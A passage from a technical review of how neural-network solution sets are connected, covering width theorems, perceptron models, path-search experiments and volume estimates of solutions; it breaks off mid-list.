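This condition links connectedness to how many examples a subnetwork can memorise. A network with two hidden layers can memorise P examples when the product of their widths is proportional to P, so widths of order √P are enough. Applying this to the last two hidden layers of a solution requires that the earlier layers give different outputs for different examples and that the second-last layer has some further variety. Removing part of the last hidden layer and retraining the output weights must also leave the loss nearly unchanged.

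Much narrower networks are enough if a linear classifier can separate the classes using part of each layer's outputs. Each hidden layer then needs only twice as many neurons as there are classes. The rise in cross-entropy along the path can be arbitrarily small, so once the last layers of two error-free networks are scaled up, the path between them can stay in the solution set. However, the raw inputs must also be linearly separable, so a network without hidden layers could solve the task.

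Nguyen and colleagues tested their condition on networks trained without dropout to perfect training accuracy. For fully connected networks with two hidden layers, the bound on the path's loss was close to zero at widths of about 200 on MNIST and 500 on CIFAR-10. Dropout stability required about 2,000 neurons per layer on MNIST and was still far from holding at 3,000 on CIFAR-10. The bound was also low for VGG-11 and for a network with ten hidden layers of 245 neurons each.

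### Required widths and real ones

For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the theorems require the following widths:

| Theorem | Pairs of networks joined | Width condition | Width for CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen, Leaky ReLU | Any two | P + 1 in the first hidden layer | 50,001 |
| Nguyen, deep ReLU | Any two | 2P in every hidden layer | 100,000 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, memorisation | Those with sufficiently varied features | About √(160P) in the last two hidden layers | About 2,900 |
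| Nguyen and colleagues, separable features | Those with linearly separable inputs and features | Twice the number of classes in every hidden layer | 20 |

The figure of 2,900 is for ten classes, two layers of equal width and a solution that still works without half of its last hidden layer. It is larger than √P, about 224, because of the constants in the theorem.

A layer of 50,001 neurons connected to the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image would have about 154 million weights and biases, and no standard layer is that wide. The path searches in earlier sections succeeded with convolutional networks that have at most hundreds of filters per layer. Nguyen's theorems do not cover these networks, so they cannot explain why the searches succeeded. The theorems about particular solutions apply to widths much closer to those used in practice, but they do not rule out separate components containing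 solutions that fail their conditions.

### Counting dimensions

Fitting P numerical targets exactly imposes P equations on a network's N weights. Each equation normally removes one dimension, just as one equation in ordinary space defines a surface and two define a curve. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) proves a version of this for smooth activation functions and squared loss when N is larger than P. The set of weights with zero loss is either empty or a smooth surface of dimension N − P, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the targets. If the network has k outputs for each of P examples, the dimension is N − kP. With 11 million weights and ten outputs for each of 50,000 images, that is 10.5 million.

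The dimension of a solution set does not determine its number of connected components, and this also applies to Li and colleagues' similar count for ReLU networks. Zhang and colleagues' two-neuron network has 2d + 2 weights and 2d targets, so its solution set has dimension 2 for every d, but the set has 2^d components.

For classification, the dimension is even less informative. The correct class only has to score strictly higher than the others, and it still does after a small enough change to the weights. Every component of the solution set therefore has the full dimension N, however many components there are.

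*The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) describes most real networks as mildly overparameterised, meaning that they have more weights than training examples but no layer with as many neurons as there are examples. Less is known about the loss of these networks than about the loss of wider ones.

### How extra neurons join reordered copies

Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, study how components merge as a network grows. They assume that the narrowest network able to fit the data has r hidden neurons and only one exact solution, apart from reordering those neurons. They also assume a smooth activation function without ReLU's rescaling symmetry, so the r! orderings are isolated points. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) finds the same pattern for ReLU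 networks that learn to imitate an equally wide network, when only the incoming weights can change.

Adding one neuron connects all r! points, because the spare neuron allows handovers like those in the earlier three-neuron example. Each handover takes three straight segments, and repeated handovers can produce any ordering of the neurons. The connected set consists of (r + 1)!(1 + r/2) flat pieces, which is 12 when two neurons become three and 60 when three become four. In deeper networks, one extra neuron in every hidden layer is enough.

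This explains how copies of one solution merge, but a wider network may also have solutions that are not copies of it. Şimşek and colleagues prove that the connected set contains every zero-loss point, but only when the data cover all possible inputs and only for certain activation functions, not including the standard sigmoid. With finite data, a wider network can fit the same examples with different functions, as in Kuditipudi and colleagues' counterexample. The assumption of isolated solutions also fails for classification, where the weights of any solution can change slightly in every direction and still solve the task.

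A connected set of solutions can still be hard to find. Şimşek and colleagues trained student networks to imitate a network with four hidden neurons. Students with five hidden neurons reached an exact solution from only a fraction of 50 random starts, while students with 45 always reached one. When a student has few spare neurons, regions of saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not minimal, far outnumber the flat pieces that make up the set of solutions.

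### Bounds from 2025 and 2026

For networks with one hidden layer and a penalty on large weights, the last width threshold in Kim and colleagues' staircase is at most Nguyen's P + 1 and can be far below P. This result covers only weights that minimise the penalised loss. Zhang and colleagues show that if two optimisers each have a connected solution set, the union of those sets is connected only if the sets touch.

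*From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) bounds how far the loss must rise on a path between any two points in a low-loss set, whether or not training would find them. The bound shrinks as the network widens, and it requires no minimum width tied to the number of examples. It applies to ReLU networks with one hidden layer, a penalty on the weights and a convex loss of bounded slope, such as cross-entropy. Freeman and Bruna had proved a similar result in 2016, but Kuditipudi and colleagues point out that it needs a width exponential in the number of inputs. Because the new bound allows a small rise, it does not prove that the set is exactly connected at any given width.

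Nguyen and colleagues left open whether every low-loss set is always connected in networks with more than two hidden layers of order √P neurons. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) still cites Nguyen's 2019 theorem for connected low-loss sets in its review of width results.

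## How does the amount of training data change the shape of the solution set?

The theorems about wide networks apply when the training set is fixed and the number of neurons grows. Statistical physicists instead fix a very simple network and add training examples. The key parameter in their models is the constraint density α = P/N, where P is the number of training examples and N is the number of weights. When the examples are random and N is large, physicists can calculate the properties of a typical solution, which is one drawn uniformly at random from the whole solution set, whether or not training would find it.

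### A single neuron

The simplest of these models is the perceptron, a single neuron with N inputs and N weights. It predicts one class if the weighted sum w·x is positive and the other if it is negative. *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks* (Malatesta, 2025) reviews the standard version, in which every input is a list of independent random numbers and every label is positive or negative with equal probability. There is no pattern to learn, so the perceptron can only memorise the examples. Requiring w·x < 0 for a negative example is the same as requiring w·(−x) > 0, so each example amounts to a random vector ξ and the requirement w·ξ > 0.

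The predictions depend only on the direction of w, so we can fix its length at √N. Weight space is then a sphere, and each example rules out half of it. If two weight vectors both satisfy w·ξ > 0, so does any average of them, and stretching the average back to length √N doesn't change the sign of w·ξ. The shortest arc between any two solutions therefore stays in the solution set, so the set is convex and has one component for any number of examples, until it becomes empty. Cover showed in 1965 that this happens at a density of 2 examples per weight, called the capacity, so a perceptron with 1,000 weights can memorise about 2,000 random examples.

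More data makes this solution set smaller but never splits it. Physicists measure how close two solutions are by their overlap, q = w·w′/N, which is 1 for identical solutions and 0 for perpendicular ones. With very few examples, the typical overlap is close to 0, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. The overlap rises as examples are added and reaches 1 at capacity, where the set has shrunk to a point.

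### Weights of +1 and −1

The binary perceptron has the same inputs and labels, but each weight can only be +1 or −1, so its weight space is the 2^N corners of a hypercube. Each example rules out half of the corners on average, so P examples leave an average of 2^(N−P) solutions, which is below one when α is above 1. The true capacity is lower, at about 0.833, because a few datasets with very many solutions inflate the average. Krauth and Mézard predicted this value in 1989. *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (Gong and Li, 2026) reports that mathematicians completed the proof only in 2026.

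Binary weights can't change continuously, so connectedness needs a different definition. In *Binary perceptron*, Abbe, Li and Sly (2021) call two solutions adjacent if they differ in a single weight. A cluster consists of all the solutions that can be reached from a given solution by changing one weight at a time, where every intermediate step is also a solution.

Under this definition, nearly every solution is a cluster of its own. Krauth and Mézard's calculations had already suggested that the clusters are very small and far apart. In 2013, Huang, Wong and Kabashima predicted more precisely that getting from a typical solution to any other requires changing a fixed fraction of all N weights at once. Physicists call such solutions frozen. At capacity, the nearest other solution differs in about 22% of the weights.

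The first proofs were for a variant that is easier to analyze, the symmetric binary perceptron, which requires the weighted sum to be close to zero, with |w·ξ| ≤ κ√N for some fixed κ. In *Frozen 1-RSB structure of the symmetric Ising perceptron* (February 2021), Perkins and Xu proved that a typical solution is isolated in this sense at every density below capacity. Their proof assumes that an explicit function has only one critical point in a given range, and their plots support this assumption. Abbe, Li and Sly proved isolation by a different method the same year.

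Both proofs start from an easier problem, in which one first picks a weight vector and then draws only examples that it satisfies. Showing that this planted solution is isolated is straightforward. Extending the result to ordinary random examples requires the number of solutions to stay close to its average, which holds for the symmetric version but not the original.

Gong and Li closed this gap in October 2026. They prove that, for the original perceptron at any positive density, all but a fraction e^(−c√N) of the solutions have no other solution within δN weight changes, where c and δ are positive constants that depend on the density. The probability of drawing a dataset for which this fails is at most e^(−c√N). Their key step, which the AI model GPT-6 proposed, is to make the number of examples random. This makes certain events independent, so they no longer have to control how much the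 number of solutions varies.

The reason for the isolation is simple. Suppose we change k of the N weights in a solution. The weighted sum for each example typically shifts by an amount of order √k, while the sums themselves are spread over a range of order √N. A given example therefore becomes misclassified with a probability of about √(k/N), up to a constant. With αN examples, the chance that none fails is roughly

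e^(−cα√(kN))

There are many ways to choose which k weights to change, but when k is a small enough fraction of N, each choice is so unlikely to work that we should expect none of them to. Even when only one weight changes, about √N examples are close enough to the boundary that they could cross it. This happens at any positive density of examples because every example involves every weight.

These solutions are isolated because of the restriction on the weights. If the weights could take intermediate values, every point on the straight line between any two solutions would classify every example correctly, because they all lie in the ordinary perceptron's solution set, which is convex. The result matters here mainly because it shows how different typical solutions can be from the ones that algorithms find.

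### The solutions that algorithms find

Many simple learning algorithms find solutions easily, even though most solutions are isolated. *Clustering of solutions in the symmetric binary perceptron* (2019) compares a landscape of isolated solutions to a golf course, flat ground with a few tiny holes. One would expect any search of such a landscape to fail, and standard Monte Carlo methods, which make random changes and tend to keep the ones that reduce errors, do get stuck. In 2015, Baldassi and colleagues proposed that the successful algorithms end up in rare regions densely packed with solutions. Later studies, summarised in *On the Atypical Solutions of the Symmetric Binary Perceptron* (2023), found that efficient algorithms return solutions surrounded by a dense region of other solutions.

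In November 2021, Abbe and colleagues proved that such regions exist. In the symmetric version, if the density is low enough, one cluster spans the hypercube and contains pairs of solutions that differ in all N weights. In the original version, for any chosen ε, if the density is low enough, one cluster contains pairs of solutions that differ in at least a fraction 1 − ε of the weights. In both versions, an algorithm that takes about N² steps finds a solution in such a cluster with high probability.

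The algorithm first sets most of the weights arbitrarily. It then picks out the examples that most need correcting and sets each weight in the next block by a vote among them. Each later round repeats this with a new block of weights and fewer examples. To build the cluster, Abbe and colleagues change one of the arbitrary weights, run the algorithm again and connect the old result to the new one through a chain of solutions. Repeating this for one weight after another extends the chain across the hypercube.

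They also prove that some large clusters survive at higher densities. In the symmetric version, a cluster whose diameter is a fixed fraction of N exists at every density below capacity. Its members satisfy the constraints by a margin proportional to √N. Changing one weight shifts a weighted sum by only 2, so many weights can change before a constraint is violated.

Only physicists' calculations describe how the dense region breaks up as data is added. Malatesta measures the surroundings of a solution by its local entropy, the logarithm of the number of solutions at a given distance, divided by the number of weights. Solutions with a large margin, which classify every example correctly with room to spare, have the densest surroundings. Up to about 0.729 examples per weight, the densest region extends to very large distances. Above about 0.748, high-margin solutions still have exponentially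 many neighbours, but each lies in its own ball, separated from the others by a gap. As of 2025, no known algorithm could reach zero error above 0.729, although solutions exist up to 0.833. The ratios at which mathematicians have proved that an efficient algorithm works are far lower. The highest is 0.1, according to the survey of such results in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

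Gong and colleagues' theorem explains why algorithms miss the isolated solutions, even though most solutions are isolated. They call an algorithm stable if a slight random change to the training data changes only a vanishing fraction of its output. If a stable algorithm solves the problem with a probability approaching 1, the probability that it returns an isolated solution approaches 0. After the data changes slightly, a stable algorithm has to find a solution close to its previous one. To return isolated solutions reliably, it would need the changed data to have exactly one solution nearby, but they prove that this cannot happen reliably, since sometimes there is none and sometimes there are several. *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (2026) addresses the same question for online algorithms, which must make decisions before they see all of their input.

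In the binary perceptron at low density, Abbe and colleagues' methods connect all the solutions that their type of algorithm finds. These are a vanishing fraction of the total, and nearly all the others are isolated. Someone who studied the perceptron only by training it and connecting the results could therefore wrongly conclude that its solutions form one large connected cluster.

### A continuous model that is not convex

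The solution set of the spherical negative perceptron changes shape gradually as training data is added, unlike that of the ordinary perceptron, which is always connected, or the binary perceptron, which almost never is. Its weights are continuous, and an example can be slightly on the wrong side of the boundary and still count as correctly classified. The requirement is w·ξ > κ√N with a negative κ, such as −0.5. Each example therefore rules out a round cap covering less than half of the sphere, and the solution set is what remains once all the caps are removed.

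Removing a few separate caps from the surface of a globe leaves one connected region, although the shortest route between two points may cross a hole. Removing many overlapping caps can leave several disconnected regions.

*The star-shaped space of solutions of the spherical negative perceptron* (Annesi, Lauditi and colleagues, 2023) calculates the average fraction of constraints violated along the shortest arc between two solutions. It uses the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered magnets that is usually reliable but not rigorous. For κ = −0.5 and a density of 1, the arc between two typical solutions violates some constraints as soon as it leaves either end. If both solutions have larger margins than the problem requires, the violations decrease, and above a certain margin they disappear. These high-margin solutions lie in a large region that is "geodesically convex",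 meaning it contains the shortest arc between any two of its points.

Solutions with still higher margins include a core that Annesi and colleagues call the kernel. Arcs that stay within the solution set connect each solution in the kernel to almost every other solution, including typical ones. The set is therefore star-shaped, like Lin and colleagues' collections of trained networks, and two arcs that meet in the kernel can connect a pair of typical solutions.

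A short calculation shows why the margin matters. Take a typical solution W₁ with margin κ and another solution W₂ with a larger margin k. A point on the straight line between them, (1 − s)W₁ + sW₂, has a margin of at least (1 − s)κ + sk. But this point lies inside the sphere, and stretching it back to length √N makes a negative margin more negative. Checking every point on the arc shows that no constraint fails if

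k ≥ κp

where p is the overlap between the two solutions. Annesi and colleagues put the edge of the kernel at a margin of about −0.171 in this example, which corresponds to an overlap of about 0.34. Two typical solutions both have a margin of −0.5, so they do not meet the condition.

The solutions that an algorithm finds again differ from typical ones. Annesi and colleagues trained the model by SGD with cross-entropy loss, and the arcs between independent runs had no violations as soon as the runs reached zero error. These solutions lay in the geodesically convex region. Simulated annealing, a slow random search, gave solutions close to typical ones. The classic perceptron algorithm with a small learning rate gave solutions with smaller margins.

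As the density rises, the star shape breaks down at a different point for each kind of solution. Annesi and colleagues drew arcs from each kind to the solutions with the largest margins they could find. Violations appeared first for the classic algorithm's solutions, then for the typical ones and last for those from SGD. They call this a disconnection, but a winding path could still connect two solutions when the arc between them has a violation. Malatesta cites separate numerical evidence that the solution set becomes disconnected at a density close to the one where violations appear on the arcs from the SGD solutions.

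### A network with 50 hidden neurons

*Take a ramble into solution spaces for classification problems in neural networks* (2019) found zero-error paths between trained solutions on random data and on MNIST, and suggested that solutions reachable by algorithms are connected. In *Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network*, Zambon, Malatesta and colleagues (2025) searched for winding paths in a network with a hidden layer. They also sampled the solution set, to compare the results of sampling, straight-line paths and path search in the same network.

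The network is a tree committee machine with 1,000 inputs and 50 hidden ReLU neurons. Each neuron receives its own group of 20 inputs, and the outgoing weights stay fixed at +1 or −1, which leaves 1,000 weights to train. Since no two neurons share any inputs, swapping neurons changes the function, so the network has no permutation symmetry. The inputs and labels are random.

The first experiments used a density of 1.8, or 1,800 examples. This is just below the density where ordinary gradient descent stops reaching zero training error, although theory predicts that solutions exist up to about 2.65. Solutions from separate runs had overlaps of about 0.6, and there was a loss barrier on the direct path between them.

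Zambon and colleagues started from these solutions and explored the surrounding weights with a sampler called hybrid Monte Carlo, which treats the weights as the position of a particle rolling over the loss surface. At each step, the sampler gives the particle a random push, follows its motion for a while, and accepts or rejects the new position. In the long run, it should visit each point with probability proportional to exp(−U/T), where U is the training loss plus a small penalty on large weights, and T is a temperature. Lowering the temperature makes the sampler favour low loss more strongly.

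At low temperatures, the training error stayed at zero, but the sampler never got far from its starting point. Overlaps were close to 1 between samples from the same start and about 0.63 between samples from different starts. At higher temperatures, the sampler moved freely, but it passed through networks that made errors. From these results alone, one would conclude that each solution sits in its own basin.

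### The double ratchet

To look for paths that the sampler had missed, Zambon and colleagues adapted a method from simulations of protein folding. They start one copy of the network at each of two solutions and let both copies move by the same random sampling as before. The only addition is a penalty that depends on the distance d between the copies and the smallest distance they have reached so far, d_min:

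- If d is at most d_min, the penalty is zero.
- If d is greater than d_min, the penalty is (k/2)(d − d_min)², where k sets its strength.

Suppose the smallest distance so far is 10. If a random move brings the copies to a distance of 9.8, there is no penalty and 9.8 becomes the new record. Going back to 10 would now incur a penalty of (k/2)(0.2)², or 0.02k. The penalty discourages the copies from moving apart again but never pulls them together, so they are free to go around obstacles, whereas a direct pull could drag them over a barrier. The run ends when the overlap between them reaches 1, and their two trajectories together form the path.

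The copies met without crossing any significant energy barrier, and the training error stayed at zero. As with the other path searches, this is strong evidence of a continuous path but not a proof. The paths were far from straight. When Zambon and colleagues drew straight lines between the two copies at various moments in a run, the loss was much higher on those lines than on the trajectories.

The meeting points from different runs were more similar to each other than the original solutions were, and had slightly lower energy. Zambon and colleagues then looked for the middle of this region by pulling five solutions towards their average, with increasing strength, until they merged into one point. The centres found this way had overlaps of about 0.90 with each other. Straight lines between them still crossed barriers, though lower ones, and the ratchet again found paths around them. The researchers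 picture the low-loss set as a spiky object, with the solutions from gradient descent on the spikes and a narrow, uneven centre through which the paths between them pass.

At a density of 1.8, the solutions could still be connected even though the sampler was trapped and the direct lines had barriers. A sampler can be trapped because the way out is narrow. If a passage is half as wide as the region around it in each of 100 directions, it takes up only about 2^(−100), or 10^(−30), of the volume of a comparable stretch of that region, and random motion will almost never enter it. As in the earlier experiments, a barrier on the direct line between two solutions doesn't rule out other paths between them. The pairs that the ratchet joined appear to be connected.

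### With fewer examples

At a density of 0.2 (200 examples for the same 1,000 weights), the sampler moved freely at every temperature Zambon and colleagues tried. Direct paths between samples still crossed a barrier at most temperatures, but the barrier disappeared as the temperature approached zero.

Some solutions at low density are still not linearly connected. The low-temperature samples have low cross-entropy, which favours solutions with large margins. Zambon and colleagues also calculated the training error between typical solutions, drawn uniformly from all those with no training errors, in the limit of a very large network. At a density of 0.1, where the problem is even easier, the straight path between two typical solutions has errors as soon as it leaves either end. Straight paths from typical solutions to those with large enough margins have no errors. The set therefore has the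 same star shape as in the negative perceptron, and minimising cross-entropy selects solutions deep inside it.

| Solutions compared | Density | Direct path | Connected another way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by gradient descent | 1.8 | Barrier | Yes, by winding paths |
| Low-temperature cross-entropy samples | 0.2 | No barrier | Not needed |
| Typical zero-error solutions | 0.1 | Errors | Yes, through a high-margin solution |
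| A typical and a high-margin solution | 0.1 | No errors | Not needed |

### From random data to practical networks

Real data has structure that random inputs and labels lack. Zambon and colleagues tested whether this matters by training a similar network to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. Each of its 32 hidden neurons received one row of the image. They used about 820 images, a density of 0.8, again just below the point where gradient descent fails. The low-loss set was still spiky and the ratchet still found low-energy paths, but the landscape was more rugged and the centre larger than with random data. This is limited evidence from one small task, but it suggests that the shape is not an artefact of random labels.

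Practical image classifiers have much lower densities. A network with 11 million weights and 50,000 training images has a density of about 0.005. Even if we count each image as nine constraints, because the correct class must score higher than nine others, the density is only 0.04. Entezari and colleagues measured high barriers on the straight lines between networks trained with cross-entropy, although there would be none if the simple models carried over. Permutation symmetry, which the perceptron and the tree committee machine lack, explains only part of the difference, since matching the neurons does not always remove the barriers.

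Density alone therefore does not determine the shape of the solution set. The ordinary perceptron's solution set is connected up to a density of 2, while that of the two-neuron network from earlier, with two examples and four weights, has two components at a density of 0.5. None of the models in this section has more than one trained layer, so they don't show how depth changes the density at which a solution set breaks up. As Zambon and colleagues point out, developers typically stop training large language models well before the models fit all their data, so low-loss sets at fairly high thresholds are more relevant to them than the exact solution set.

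The calculations are also incomplete within the simple models, because results about typical solutions hold for almost all solutions but may not hold for rare ones. In the negative perceptron at low density, a separate component containing one solution in every e^(N/100) would disconnect the solution set without affecting any of the averages that Annesi and colleagues computed.

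## What does a small volume of solutions imply about random initialisation?

Results about typical solutions weigh each part of the solution set by its volume. Volume also matters at the start of training, when the weights are drawn at random, usually from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero. A set's volume fraction is the probability that such a draw lands in it.

For a realistic task, the volume fraction of the solution set is extremely small. There are 10^50,000 ways to assign ten class labels to 50,000 images, and each setting of the weights produces at most one of them, so the average volume fraction of a labelling is at most 10^(−50,000). The correct labels may have a much larger share than average, but a random start will almost never produce them, so training has to find weights that do. A small volume does not imply that the solutions are isolated from one another,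 or that the random start determines which one a network reaches.

### Volume does not count pieces

The two-neuron network with 2^d components has to put d opposite pairs of inputs in the positive class. Suppose that the pairs are perpendicular to one another and that every weight is an independent draw from the same Gaussian distribution. The network solves the task if both outgoing weights are positive, which has probability 1/4, and if the two neurons respond to different members of every pair. The second condition has probability 1/2 for each pair, independently of the others. The volume fraction is therefore

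1/4 × 2^(−d) = 2^(−(d+2))

For d = 10, this is 1/4,096, divided equally among 1,024 components.

The solutions of a linear perceptron with 12 examples and at least 12 weights can have a volume fraction of 1/4,096 and still form one connected set. If the inputs are linearly independent, the perceptron can produce all 2^12 = 4,096 labellings. Each random draw of the weights produces exactly one labelling, so the average volume fraction across labellings is 1/4,096. The solution set for every labelling is convex and therefore connected.

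The number of components can also fall while the volume barely changes. In the smallest example, with inputs 1 and −1 both in the positive class, a network with m hidden neurons has a volume fraction of

(1 − 2^(1−m)) / 4

The term in brackets is the probability that each input has at least one neuron responding to it. Given that, each output is positive with probability 1/2. Adding a third neuron joins the two components into one but raises the volume fraction only from 1/8 to 3/16. The fraction never exceeds 1/4, however many neurons the network has.

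### A small set can be close to most starting points

In high dimensions, a set can have a tiny volume and still lie close to almost every random draw. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Borell and, independently, Sudakov and Tsirelson proved in the 1970s, quantifies this. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below z. If a set has probability Φ(−a), then at least a fraction Φ(r − a) of all draws lie within distance r of it, measured in standard deviations of a single weight. The worst case is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary.

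For a set with probability 2^(−100), a is about 11.5. Since Φ(1.645) is 95%, the set lies within about 11.5 + 1.645 ≈ 13 units of 95% of draws. This distance does not depend on the number of weights, but the length of a typical draw is the square root of that number. With a million weights, a typical draw has length 1,000, and the nearest solution is usually within about 13 units.

For example, in a perceptron with a million weights and 100 perpendicular inputs, a random start classifies each example correctly with probability 1/2, so solutions fill exactly 2^(−100) of the volume. The start gets about 50 examples wrong, and moving the weights by about one unit along an example's input typically corrects it without affecting the others. Because these moves are perpendicular, their combined distance is only about √50, or 7. A random step of that total length would almost never work, because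 it would have to point the right way along dozens of particular directions out of a million.

The bound grows slowly as the volume fraction p shrinks, roughly as √(2 ln(1/p)). Suppose that, in a network with 11 million weights, the solutions producing the correct CIFAR-10 labels filled only the average volume fraction for a labelling, 10^(−50,000). The solution set would still lie within about 480 units of 95% of starting points, which are typically about 3,300 units from the origin.

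With N weights, the bound exceeds the length of a typical draw once ln(1/p) is larger than about N/2, which makes it useless. In a ReLU network without biases, shrinking all the weights by the same factor leaves the predictions unchanged. So if the task has any solutions, some are arbitrarily close to zero, and every starting point is within about its own length of a solution, whatever the value of p.

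The inequality also applies to each component separately. If a network with a million weights had two components, each with probability 2^(−100), at least 90% of starting points would be within about 13 units of both. A starting point close to the solution set can therefore be close to more than one component.

Ariosto (2024), in *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks*, gives a related argument for networks that learn to imitate a known function. With few training examples, so many solutions fail to recover the function that one probably lies near any random starting point. As examples are added, the volume of the solution set shrinks exponentially and mainly the correct solutions remain. The argument concerns regression rather than classification, and Ariosto describes it as preliminary.

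### Training in a random subspace

A few random directions can be enough to get from a random start to a solution. Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, tested this on small image classifiers. They drew a random starting point w₀ and k random directions, which form the columns of a matrix A. They then trained only the k numbers in θ, with the network's weights given by

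w = w₀ + Aθ

A run succeeded if it reached a chosen training accuracy. As the number of directions, k, increased, the success rate rose sharply from near 0 to near 1 at a threshold. The networks had between about 20,000 and 272,000 weights, and the threshold was a small fraction of that total. Higher target accuracies required more directions. Training all the weights for a few steps before choosing the directions usually lowered the threshold.

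The perceptron with 100 perpendicular inputs has a similar threshold, which we can calculate exactly. By the counting argument behind Cover's capacity result, the probability that k random directions through a random start contain a solution equals the probability of getting at most k heads in 100 coin tosses:

| Random directions k | Probability that a solution lies in the subspace |
|---|---|
| 0 (the start alone) | 2^(−100) |
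| 40 | 3% |
| 50 | 54% |
| 60 | 98% |

Sixty directions are usually enough even if the perceptron has a million weights.

Larsen and colleagues explain the threshold using Gordon's escape theorem. The theorem uses the set of directions from the starting point to every point in the low-loss set. The Gaussian width of this set of directions measures how far it extends, on average, along a random axis, and the square of the width acts as a dimension. If k plus the squared width is well below N, a random k-dimensional subspace almost certainly misses the low-loss set. Success with a small k therefore implies that the squared width is close to N. For the perceptron above, the squared width is only about 50 below N.

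The reverse implication is reliable only for convex sets. For other sets, a large width guarantees that the subspace hits the convex hull, which also includes the space between the set's points. For example, the corners of a hypercube, seen from its centre, have a squared width of about 0.64N. But they are isolated points, and a random subspace with fewer than N dimensions has zero probability of hitting any of them. So we can't tell from the width alone whether a set is connected.

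The thresholds in these experiments are fairly loose, because Larsen and colleagues compared the subspace runs with full networks trained for only three to five passes through the data. They also matched the full network's accuracy with between 20 and 60 directions, but they chose these directions from an earlier run that trained the full network.

### The volume around one trained network

For a large network, drawing random weights until some of them work would take far too long. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, instead estimate the volume of a region around one trained network. They choose a random direction u and search for the distance r(u) at which the network's behaviour has changed by a fixed amount. In N dimensions, the volume of the region is

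(volume of a ball of radius 1) × (average of r(u)^N over all directions)

The region contains only points that a straight line of acceptable networks joins to the trained one, so it is connected by definition.

The formula is exact, but a sample of random directions usually gives far too small a volume. With a million weights, a direction in which the region extends 1% further contributes 10^4,321 times as much to the average. Very rare directions therefore account for almost all the volume, and an ordinary sample misses them. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid with 1,000 axes, half with radius 1 and half with radius 10. Nearly every random direction gives a distance of about 1.4, but a ball with the same volume as the ellipsoid would have a radius of about 3.2, so the estimated volume is too small by a factor of about 10^352.

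Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by sampling flatter directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. In large networks, they identify these directions using the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser already keeps. They also replace ordinary volume with probability under the initial distribution, because some weights don't affect the outputs and would make the ordinary volume infinite.

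Their largest example is Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights. They measured changes in behaviour by the KL divergence, which is zero when two models predict the same probabilities for the next token and grows as their predictions diverge. With an average divergence of at most 0.01 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the estimated probability of drawing a network in the region is

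1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸)

or 1 in a number with about 360 million digits. The estimate changes with the threshold, roughly in proportion to its (N/2)th power. Allowing ten times as much divergence would therefore increase the probability by a factor of about 10^(15 million), which would still leave an exponent of around −345 million.

This figure does not cover all networks that predict text as well as Pythia 31M. Reordering its neurons gives equally good networks elsewhere in weight space, but these copies barely affect the total, because a layer of 1,000 neurons has about 10^2,568 orderings, which is negligible next to 10^(360 million). There may also be a vast number of good networks that make different predictions, and the estimate does not measure their volume. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true values.

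The isoperimetric bound is too loose to be useful at such a small probability. It places the region within about 41,000 units of most starting points, but a typical starting point is only about 5,600 units from the origin, and two independent starting points are typically about 7,900 units apart.

### Guess and check

With few training examples, one can estimate the solution set's volume fraction by drawing random weights and recording how often they make no errors. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), Chiang and colleagues used this method, called guess and check, to train networks. They found that these networks generalised much like those trained by gradient descent, and proposed the volume hypothesis. It holds that solutions that work well on new data occupy much more volume than those that work badly, and that training finds good solutions mainly for this reason.

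The hypothesis matters for connectedness because path searches test only trained solutions. One component was estimated earlier to hold at least 98.5% of trained LeNet5 networks at a loss threshold of 0.1. If training sampled the low-loss set in proportion to volume, that component would also hold at least 98.5% of the set's volume. If training favours unusual solutions, the searches provide much less information about the rest of the set.

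Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that training does favour unusual solutions, at least when data is scarce. They used pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, usually with at most 32 training images. In one experiment, they used guess and check and SGD to collect 2,000 LeNet networks each that correctly classified 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With Chiang and colleagues' initialisation, which draws every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, average test accuracy was 82.8% for guess and check and 83.6% for SGD. With a standard initialisation, SGD's average rose to 96.3%, while that of guess and check stayed about the same.

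The difference arises because large initial weights produce large scores. Once SGD has corrected every error, the loss and its gradient are so small that training almost stops. Guess and check is unaffected because changing the scale of a whole layer doesn't change the predictions. Peleg and Hein also started SGD, with the standard initialisation, from 500 solutions found by guess and check. Average test accuracy rose from 82.5% to 95%, so SGD moved from typical solutions to atypical ones. Like the SGD solutions in the negative perceptron, these had larger margins. Peleg and Hein compared the networks only before and after training, so their results don't establish whether the training error stayed at zero in between. If it did, the typical solutions were connected to the better ones.

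They also found that widening LeNet from 269 to 43,746 weights left the volume fraction for MNIST almost unchanged, while adding layers reduced it. Connectedness can change greatly even when the volume fraction stays constant, because extra width can join components that were separate in a narrower network.

The volume also depends on the labels. If a network's predictions were independent coin tosses, the probability of classifying all 128 images correctly would be 2^(−128), or about 3 × 10^(−39). Peleg and Hein used guess and check successfully on 128 images of 0 and 7, which would have been practically impossible at those odds. Random networks must therefore separate these two digits far more often than coin tosses would.

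### Counting networks by their accuracy

Guess and check becomes impractical as the number of examples grows. The Wang-Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics, can estimate how much of weight space corresponds to each level of accuracy, even when the volumes differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude. Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024), in *Density of states in neural networks*, applied it to networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, where volume is simply the number of networks. The algorithm keeps a running estimate g of the number of networks at each error level, and repeats four steps:

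1. Flip a few weights and count the new network's errors.
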